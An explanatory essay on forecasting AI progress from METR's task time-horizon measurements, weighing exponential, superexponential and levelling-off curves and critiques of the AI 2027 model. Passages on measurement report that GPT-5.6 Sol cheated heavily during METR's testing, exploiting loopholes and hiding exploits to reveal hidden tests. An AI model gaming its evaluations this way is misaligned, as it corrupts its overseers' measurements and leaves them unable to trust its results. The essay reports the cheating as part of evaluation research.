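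These corrections affect Opus 4.6 much more than older models, so they flatten the line as well as lowering its end. A line through only GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 gives a rough idea of the effect. GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, was released about 35 months before Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, the doubling time is about 139 days and the work-month is 1.4 years away. At 5.3 hours, the doubling time is 164 days and the work-month is 2.2 years away. The most pessimistic treatment in the table therefore delays the work-month by about ten months, slightly less than the difference between the shortest and longest windows.

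METR also has the fewest human timings for long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that last eight hours or more had human timings. Kwa's note reports a colleague's concern that a consistent error in the other estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. A similar problem arose when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with lengths guessed by annotators. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, which is probably too short because the annotators had underestimated the easy issues. Four issues that the annotators expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average.

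By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's task set could measure. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had already called the set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report and said that it would need longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that the plot ended with Mythos. They also see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty should hold for longer tasks, if METR manages to build them. The line from 12 hours to 167 therefore runs through a range that METR has almost no way to measure.

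Cheating can also make a model's measured horizon unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard testing software. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours, R&D World reported. Discarding those attempts instead gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Discarding them also meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust.

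The highest value is 4.6 doublings above the lowest. Sol was still 3.9 doublings short of a work-month under the standard rule, but had already passed that mark under the most generous one. Better statistics cannot settle which rule is right, because the rules measure different things. A forecaster interested in useful work has good reason to count cheating as failure. However, such a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to do a task, since the model might have solved it honestly if the loophole had been closed.

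### How long an unexplained trend should last

In May 2026 Scott Alexander defended extrapolation with an argument that doesn't depend on the quality of METR's curve. His Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids (S-shaped curves) responds to people who answer every chart of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually level off. He agrees that they do, but says that the critics rarely know when. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out, energy forecasters year after year expected the growth of solar power to stall, and in early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a levelling curve to METR's data just before the next model exceeded it.

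Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. Where that isn't possible, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the era of large-scale AI training began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and Lindy's law gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within the next two.

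The figure follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment of its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old will end within another s years only if that fraction is greater than t / (t + s), so

probability of ending within s years = 1 − t / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. It reaches one half when s equals t, so the median remaining life is seven years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the average remaining life under this Pareto distribution is infinite, because extremely long trends are not unlikely enough to keep it finite.

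The estimate depends on when the trend is taken to have started. If the relevant trend is deep learning since 2012, the chance that it ends within two years falls to about 12%. If it is the faster growth since the start of 2024, the chance rises to 46%. Forecasters who choose the 89-day doubling time because the process changed in 2024 should also accept the shorter track record. A faster trend has a shorter record but needs less time to reach the work-month milestone, and these two effects nearly cancel. Applied in February 2026, the formula gives the trend since 2019 a 78% chance of lasting until the milestone, and the trends since 2023 and 2024 about 70% each.

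An "end" here is any change in the trend, including an acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown must be lower than 22%. The argument also doesn't show how sharp the change would be.

Forecasters can test the rule against what they know about the inputs. Kwa and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has doubled every 6 to 10 months. Seven more years at that pace would multiply it by about 340 to 16,000. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a run at the end of those seven years would cost between about $50 billion and $2.4 trillion. Cotra thought a company might manage to spend the lower amount, but the higher one is several times her ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

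This makes seven more years at the same rate look less likely than the even chance that Lindy's law gives, unless better algorithms replace much of compute's contribution to progress. But Alexander reports that forecasters who study the known inputs expect developers can keep scaling at the current rate for a few more years, which suggests that the 22% chance Lindy's law gives of the trend ending within two years may be too high. His rule is most useful against a sceptic who predicts an imminent plateau without naming a cause. It gives much weaker support to extending the trend into the 2030s.

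### What a longer horizon does not mean

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) took a doubling of the 80% horizon about every seven months to mean that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year. It concluded that AI would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, but added that the trend might not apply to real-world tasks.

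The arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years at that rate, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. But "5,000 times more capable" is a bad description of the result, because the factor multiplies the length of tasks. METR has put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 or 5.4 minutes, depending on the task set, and 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter. GPT-4's 80% horizon is therefore something like 35 to 80 seconds, and 5,000 times that is about 50 to 110 hours. The forecast amounts to an AI that succeeds four times out of five on self-contained software tasks that would take a newcomer between one and three working weeks, which would be remarkable.

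Besides recalculating the horizons, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without converting the answer into hours. When rescaled, these abilities almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's published horizons. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds about the same amount of ability. The ability scale has no natural zero, so nobody can say that one AI has 5,000 times as much ability as another, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

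The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work unattended or how many tasks it completes. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. An AI with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily unreliable on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

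"Doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation", Kwa wrote in his note for METR. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Some work isn't worth handing over until the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, a level METR can't measure with its data. Kwa says researchers would need to record how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves to estimate from time horizons how much AI speeds up research.

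## The case for growth faster than exponential

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, thinks the time horizon will eventually reach infinity. If AI one day outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. In his January note for METR, Kwa calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how sharply growth would accelerate.

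The AI 2027 forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45% probability to growth faster than exponential, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth, while Nikola Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The model added any speed-up from AI helping with research separately.

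They gave two brief reasons for expecting acceleration. METR's time horizons had been doubling about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. The step from a one-month task to a two-month task also seemed smaller for people than the step from a one-day task to a two-day task.

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that neither the data nor these reasons justified the model's curve. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published late that year, gives the fullest version of the case for acceleration.

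### What an infinite horizon would mean

METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI with an infinite 80% horizon would only have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks people can do, however long they take. Some people find an infinite horizon absurd, because some problems will always be too hard for any given AI. The AI Futures Project attributes this reaction to defining length by intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps a task requires. No AI would ever have an infinite horizon under that definition. The project also says that it has yet to see a precise definition of intrinsic difficulty, and that METR's data may not match one anyway.

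Kwa and colleagues had already made this argument in their original paper. If an AI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, then its success rate stays at or above 80% for tasks of any length, and its 80% horizon is infinite. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon will have grown from its present value to infinity in a finite time, which is impossible with exponential growth.

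The logic is sound, but being better than people doesn't guarantee an 80% success rate. An AI could beat people at every length and still fail more and more often as tasks get longer, as METR's human testers did. Lifland and Jurkovic originally raised this problem, in a passage that titotal quotes, and said it wasn't clear that AI would ever reach infinite horizons.

By late 2025 the project had become more confident. Its definition of success requires the AI to finish a task as quickly as a typical human coder at the company would, using no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and more computation. For an AI with better long-term planning than any human, the project sees three possible relationships between task length and success:

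- Success rises with length, because the extra time and computation more than make up for the extra work. The 80% horizon is infinite.
- Success falls with length but levels off above 80%. The horizon is again infinite.
- Success eventually falls below 80%, but only on extraordinarily long tasks. The horizon is enormous but finite.

The project considers the finite case much less likely than the other two, though not negligible. A thought experiment supports this view. Imagine the company's human coders running at 100 times their normal speed. If they always performed the same way, they would finish every task in time and have an infinite horizon. If luck plays a part, they can still make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

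1 − (1 − p)^100

For p = 2% this is 87%, above the required 80%. At a million times human speed, p could be as low as 1.6 in a million. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coders can tell when they have succeeded. Both assumptions are reasonable for a program with good tests, but much less so for a ten-year research project, where a bad early decision may spoil every attempt and nobody knows for years whether the result is good.

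METR would also have trouble recognising an AI whose success rate levelled off, because it fits a logistic curve, in which success falls towards zero on long enough tasks unless the slope is exactly zero. Describing an AI whose success rate dropped from 99% on short tasks to a steady 85% on long ones would require a different curve.

Another way to get an infinite horizon is to change the success rate required. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post from the online debate over METR's data, compares AI's success rate with that of humans at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50% or 80%. The post argues that a horizon measured this way probably grows hyperbolically, becoming infinite on a definite date, while METR's fixed-rate horizon probably grows exponentially. If so, AI could overtake people on tasks of every length while METR's horizon continued to grow exponentially.

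Even if the horizon becomes infinite, the argument only shows that growth must accelerate at some point before then. The trend could stay almost exponential for years and turn upwards just before that point. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable, but guesses that the change will be less abrupt and show up earlier. A forecast for the next few years depends on that guess, which the infinite-horizon argument doesn't support.

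### Why longer tasks might get easier to add

The project's other argument does bear on timing. It divides the skills behind a task, very roughly, into specialised knowledge and "long-horizon agency": making and revising plans, breaking a task into parts, sensing which directions are promising, and noticing mistakes. Someone working on a months-long project uses these agency skills repeatedly as they split the project into subtasks, attempt one, and then either move on or go back and change the plan.

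Extending an AI's time horizon from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, and one piece of knowledge may be little help with the next. Better agency would matter most in going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks. Long tasks draw on similar agency skills, so an improvement that helps with one should help with many. The project therefore expects each doubling to need less additional effective compute as horizons lengthen.

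titotal doubts the underlying claim even for people. An amateur can often do a week's programming job by following tutorials and copying code, he says, whereas a year-long job calls for somebody with years of experience. He is more sceptical still about language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

Both sides are relying on intuition. The little evidence available comes from Fithian's re-estimate of METR's data, in which difficulty rose by a fairly steady amount with each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes. Doublings therefore show no sign of getting easier within the range METR can measure, which ends at 30 hours. But Lifland guesses that substantial acceleration starts for tasks somewhere between weeks and months long, so the data neither support nor refute him.

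The argument applies only to horizons measured in human time. The AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially. If the project is right about both the index and the horizon, the rough ratio of five index points per doubling of the horizon can't last, because each successive doubling would correspond to fewer points.

### The formula for shrinking doublings

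"Superexponential" describes a large family of curves. Lifland and Jurkovic chose one of the simplest members, the rule from the earlier worked example, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction α less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, n doublings take a total time of

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

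The horizon at that time is the starting horizon H₀ multiplied by 2^n, which simplifies to

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative because ln(1 − α) is negative. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6 and the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. After that, the formula gives meaningless values. For 2030, titotal got a complex number with a negative real part.

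The singularity also has a large effect on dates well before it. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to various thresholds measured in working hours. It excludes any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 8% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one month) | 42 | 31 | 28 |
| 20,000 hours (10 years) | 73 | 42 | 37 |
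| 2.4 million hours (1,200 years) | 104 | 48 | 41 |
| Infinite | never | 56 | 45 |

Raising the time-horizon threshold from 167 hours to 20,000 delays the forecast date by about 31 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only 9 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years. Moving from the bottom of that interval to the top delays the date by more than five years on the exponential curve, but by 13 months on the accelerating one. A forecaster who adopts the accelerating curve therefore hardly needs to decide which level of capability to use as the threshold.

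The value of α matters much more. titotal complained that the 10% looked arbitrary, and that the original model included uncertainty in many less important inputs but not in this one. Lifland and Jurkovic had given reasons for expecting acceleration but none for this particular rate. Lifland soon added uncertainty about the rate. Kwa says in his note for METR that, in the project's later model, plausible values of the corresponding parameter can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

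Lifland later tried to estimate the rate from his own experience of programming. He judged how hard it is to extend the horizon from one hour to four, from one week to four, and from one year to four, without first calculating what his answers would imply for the model. His answers for hours and weeks implied that each doubling needs about 7% less progress than the last, while those for weeks and years implied 30% less. By his estimates, the model's single rate was therefore too fast for short tasks and too slow for long ones.

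The mismatch makes little difference to the dates. Suppose each doubling takes 7% less time than the last until the horizon reaches one working week, and 30% less after that. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon reaches 167 hours in 31 months and 20,000 hours in 35. With a steady 10% reduction, it takes 28 and 37 months. The project tried other functions but found none that was about as simple and matched Lifland's intuitions better. It kept the original form and used 8% as its central value, partly because 30% fitted past data badly.

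In the newer model, each doubling needs less effective compute than the one before, rather than less time. The two versions are equivalent as long as effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate.

### The same date from any starting point

The time until the horizon becomes infinite, T₀/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon H₀. titotal pointed out that an AI starting with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day, given the same doubling time and α.

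The date at which the curve reaches a given threshold barely depends on the starting point either. If the curve starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a reduction by a factor of 60 billion, it reaches 20,000 hours after 45 months instead of 37. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with this change and found that the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, but only because more than half the simulated futures didn't use the accelerating curve. A forecast of when AI will master long tasks ought to depend heavily on how long a task AI can manage today, so this insensitivity looks like a serious fault.

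The AI Futures Project answers that the test lowers the starting horizon but should also lengthen the initial doubling time. Its reasons for acceleration tie the difficulty of a doubling to the length of the tasks, not to the date. An AI with a much shorter horizon would therefore be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Lowering the starting horizon should shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time falls to 4.5 months only when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

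Fifteen minutes is 19.8 doublings above one millisecond. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI with a horizon of one millisecond has a doubling time of about 36 months, and its horizon becomes infinite after 30 years. If the forecaster lowers the starting horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged, the horizon still becomes infinite after 45 months.

The reply answers the objection as titotal put it. The formula gave an absurd answer because the test combined a nanosecond horizon with a doubling time that applies to a 15-minute horizon. But the original simulation didn't link doubling time to horizon, so the Reddit user had found a real flaw in the software. Lifland had already partly fixed it in May 2025 by replacing the fixed 45% chance of acceleration with one that started at 25% and rose as the horizon grew. The change moved the median arrival date back by five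 months.

An error that doubled every model's measured horizon would leave the measured doubling time at 4.5 months, so the horizon would still become infinite after 45 months. That date depends only on the measured doubling time and α, and α does not come from data.

### Two curves through the same points

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the shrinking-doubling formula, for which the best fit was a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38%. The other, which he called "quadexp", has an exponent that is quadratic in time:

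H(t) = H₀ × 2^(Bt + At²)

Here t is in years, H₀ is again 9.5 minutes, B is 2.17 and A is 0.1. The number of doublings per year rises steadily, from about 2.2 in 2025 to 3.2 in 2030. This curve therefore also grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date.

The fits were almost equally good, and both were better than the curves AI 2027 actually used. titotal's parameters give the following 80% horizons:

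| Start of | Shrinking doublings | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 2021 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2026 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2027 | 15 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 2029 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |

The curve with shrinking doubling times predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, while titotal puts the exponential curve's prediction at a few months. Data from before 2025 could not have distinguished the two curves, and in early 2026 the gap between them was still smaller than METR's usual error of a factor of two in each direction. The gap exceeds that error in 2027. By then, however, if 50% horizons remain four to six times as long as 80% horizons, both curves predict 50% horizons beyond 16 hours, where METR's present tasks stop giving reliable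 measurements. METR would need longer tasks to find out which curve is more accurate.

Later comparisons reached similar conclusions. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability, including one that accelerates and one that levels off, and found that the data gave little help in choosing between them: "your priors rule here". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line since 2023. Two separate straight lines fitted those three measures best. For METR's horizon, this means one exponential followed by a faster one, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which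 work through a problem at length before answering.

That result fits titotal's reading of the recent speed-up better than AI 2027's. He had argued that the speed-up might be a faster exponential or a temporary boost, and that neither would justify expecting every future doubling to be quicker than the last. The result doesn't rule out doubling times that keep shrinking, since a few years of noisy data can make gradual acceleration look like an abrupt change. But a forecaster can't cite the speed-up as evidence for continuous acceleration when a single change of pace explains it at least as well.

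The AI Futures Project mostly agrees. It says it likes titotal's demonstration that many lines fit the same data, and it doesn't treat the recent speed-up as strong evidence. It bases its choice of curve on the arguments about infinite horizons and agency skills. These give some reason to prefer shrinking doublings to quadexp over the very long run, since quadexp never becomes infinite. But they don't support putting the infinity in 2029 rather than 2045, because a curve could follow quadexp for decades and then bend upwards. So titotal's objection to the date stands even if the project is right about where the trend must end up.

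The AI Futures Project nevertheless became more confident in superexponential growth. It said, after thinking further about its arguments, that it should have given such growth a higher probability than Lifland's original 45%. Its forecast dates still moved later because other parts of the model changed. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because it better modelled how AI speeds up research.

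## The case that growth will level off

Sceptics can accept that progress sped up with reasoning models and still expect it to slow. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If reasoning is a technique in its early, fast phase, growth will slow as developers use up the easy improvements, unless another technique takes over.

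### A chain of S-curves

A smooth trend can hide this dependence on new techniques. Suppose each technique eventually multiplies the time horizon by 16, which is four doublings, and then stops helping. If a new technique arrives every 28 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average, close to METR's long-run rate. A forecaster who extends that line assumes that the next technique will arrive on time, which can't be seen from the chart. Growth could therefore level off even if there is no limit on how capable AI could become, as long as each technique has a limit and the next one takes long enough to arrive.

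Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives a reason to think the recent speed-up is temporary. He argues that developers are scaling up methods that are much more expensive to scale, but that they started from a very low level. For illustration, suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's computing budget and the developer increases that amount tenfold each year. After two years it takes as much as the whole original budget, and from then on it can't grow much faster than the budget itself. Popst adds that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up at least 18 months before AI began helping researchers with their coding, so AI coding help can't have caused the speed-up.

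### The competing hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, turned the argument into a statistical model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They used METR's published results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve to the models' time horizons. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve, but reported an inflection point far in the future.

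Ge and colleagues then split capability into two components:

horizon = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here d is a model's release date, b is its base capability, which comes from its size and training data, and r is the quality of its reasoning. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The fitted constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes. The components multiply because reasoning boosts whatever the base model can already do. Ge and colleagues think this is realistic but say it needs much more validation.

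They tried logistic curves, exponentials and B-splines (flexible curves made of polynomial pieces) as the shapes of b and r. The table gives each model's error on the 15 AIs used to fit it. The last column is the root mean squared error, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two components, logistic | 203.69 | 14 |
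| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two components, B-spline | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two components, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

Modelling base capability and reasoning as logistic curves puts their inflection points at 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026, respectively. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

The errors can't rank the shapes, although they appear to strongly support levelling off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were fitted with different loss functions (measures of error). Their single logistic curve minimises squared error in the horizon itself, which is the measure the table reports. METR's line minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-component models maximise the likelihood of the AIs' results on individual tasks. These differences matter a lot.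 The two-component exponential model reduces to METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should fit at least as well with the same loss function, but its error in the table is more than eight times larger.

The choice of loss function probably also explains why the two teams found such different inflection points. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, the tenfold error adds only 0.09 to the squared error in minutes, while a 10% miss on a model with a two-hour horizon adds 144. The early models thus have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, whereas a fit in logarithms gives a tenfold error the same weight at any horizon. Logarithms are the better choice here because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall, but the growth rate in METR's data rises after 2023. The best-fitting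 single logistic curve in logarithms therefore has a ceiling so high that it is practically an exponential.

Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several evenly spaced logistic curves, one for each technique in a chain, grows exponentially until the earliest curve reaches its inflection point, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last. For example, three techniques that each double capability every 21 months will together double it every seven months. The doubling time rises to 10.5 months when one of them levels off and to 21 months when a second does, and growth stops when the third does. With a fixed set of techniques, doubling times should therefore lengthen well before the plateau. METR's doubling times have shortened, so the argument holds only if reasoning arrived late and grew fast.

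### The test against later models

Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of about 12 hours, came out in the same month as the paper. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the Wharton curve first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

The single logistic curve's forecast has not held up. The curve puts its inflection point in spring 2025, when o3, one of the best models, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the implied ceiling is just under four hours. When METR changed its task set in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives nearly six hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, an estimate that METR's own staff call extremely noisy. Because the interval starts below six hours, this result made the ceiling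 unlikely but did not rule it out. By May, the best models had reached METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so a six-hour ceiling was no longer credible.

Until July, the two-component model's projection was close to METR's exponential, which had implied a horizon of about 3.2 hours for February. Opus 4.6 beat both forecasts by a similar margin, so its result doesn't favour either curve. The two forecasts diverge in the second half of 2026. Under the two-component model, reasoning would be at half its ceiling in June and base capability would be well past its own inflection point, leaving room for little more than one further doubling of the horizon.

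GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 11.3 hours in June is poor evidence of a plateau, even though it is slightly lower than Opus 4.6's score four months earlier. The scoring counts cheating as failure, and METR (2026) describes Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

Later evidence goes against the predicted slowdown, at least on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

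METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident about that, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check it.

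The Pennsylvania team gave a later version of the paper, for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still puts the inflection point in the past, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

The missed date refutes a ceiling of a few hours and casts doubt on the method that produced it. The general argument could still be right, because models that exceed one estimated ceiling may be approaching a higher one. Ge and colleagues also predicted a plateau only if there was no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and said that only experts in the field could judge whether to expect one. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because defenders of the forecast can credit any overshoot to a new technique. For a fair test, Ge and colleagues would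 have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

The argument has better support when it is limited to work that depends on judgement. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so its benefits may not spread to such work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's study, the one measure that showed no acceleration came from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Scores on judgement may be low today and still be rising quickly, so these results don't show that progress has stopped. But they do give forecasters a reason not to assume that growth on checkable tasks applies to everything else.

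### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Logistic growth is exponential growth with a small brake. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes it as an exponential minus a quadratic term, which in the notation used earlier is

dx/dt = r × x − r × x² / K

When x is far below the ceiling K, the second term is tiny. Solving the equation shows exactly how little the brake affects the early data. With m as the date of the inflection point, the earlier logistic formula and the exponential that matches its early course become

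logistic: x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

exponential: E(t) = K × e^(r × (t − m))

Dividing one by the other gives

E / x = 1 / (1 − x/K)

When the logistic curve is at 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is 11% higher (1/0.9 times as high). The last column of the table assumes an initial doubling time of seven months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Height of exponential relative to logistic | Time from inflection point |
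|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 46 months before |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 22 months before |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 11 months before |
| 50% | 2 times | at the inflection point |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 months after |

The gap between a logistic curve and the exponential it initially follows doesn't reach METR's usual factor-of-two error until the inflection point. Measuring many models makes the two easier to tell apart, and METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual values. But a forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential will fit the early part of the logistic curve even more closely.

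Three perfect measurements would be enough to determine a logistic curve, but a real trend may not be logistic, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They describe S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the lower one reaches its halfway point, so no measurements before then, however precise, could tell them apart. Fitting a logistic curve would still produce a definite ceiling, because in a logistic curve the early slowing determines the later slowing. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

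The estimates also tend to be too low. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection point arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. They therefore recommend treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect whatever slows growth to act early and strongly.

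The dates in the Pennsylvania paper fit this pattern. The single logistic curve reaches its inflection point about five months before the release of the last model in the data, and the reasoning component reaches its own six to seven months after that release. At most seven of the 15 models use reasoning, and all of them came out before the date when reasoning begins to level off in the fit.

### Trends that levelled off, and trends that didn't

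Forecasters have often been too early in predicting that growth would level off, as in the solar forecasts that Alexander collected in Astral Codex Ten. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues found that others had kept predicting an imminent peak since then, while production rose. They also cite a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

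Airspeed records levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander describes three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and finally ramjets. Engineers improved each one until it approached its limits and then replaced it with a better one. Ramjets reached their limit too, but nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor. This history clearly illustrates the sceptics' argument. It also shows how forecasters can predict a plateau too early, because someone who correctly identified the limits of propellers and forecast a plateau from them would have missed the faster aircraft that turbojets and ramjets made possible.

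These examples don't show how often such forecasts fail, because Alexander chose his to mock people who expect every exponential to flatten immediately, and Sandberg and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate a statistical problem. The contrast between airspeed and oil is more informative. Alexander says that a good engineer could have worked out the limit of a ramjet, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for its successor. Neither would have needed to fit a curve to past speed records. The oil forecasters also had a sound reason to expect a peak, because oil is finite, but they didn't know how much of it companies could eventually extract at an acceptable cost.

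*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a plateau could lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point, so a sceptic about AI needs to estimate how high the plateau is as well as explain why there would be one. The best candidates for making that estimate are the supplies of chips, electricity, money and training data, which forecasters can measure without using the capability trend.

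## What the AI 2027 model held fixed, and how its dates moved

The AI 2027 timelines model combines a growth curve, a threshold and a speed-up from AI research in one simulation. Its authors published the code in April 2025 and offered to pay for criticism, so outsiders could rerun the model and look for mistakes. The authors later measured how far each correction moved the forecast date.

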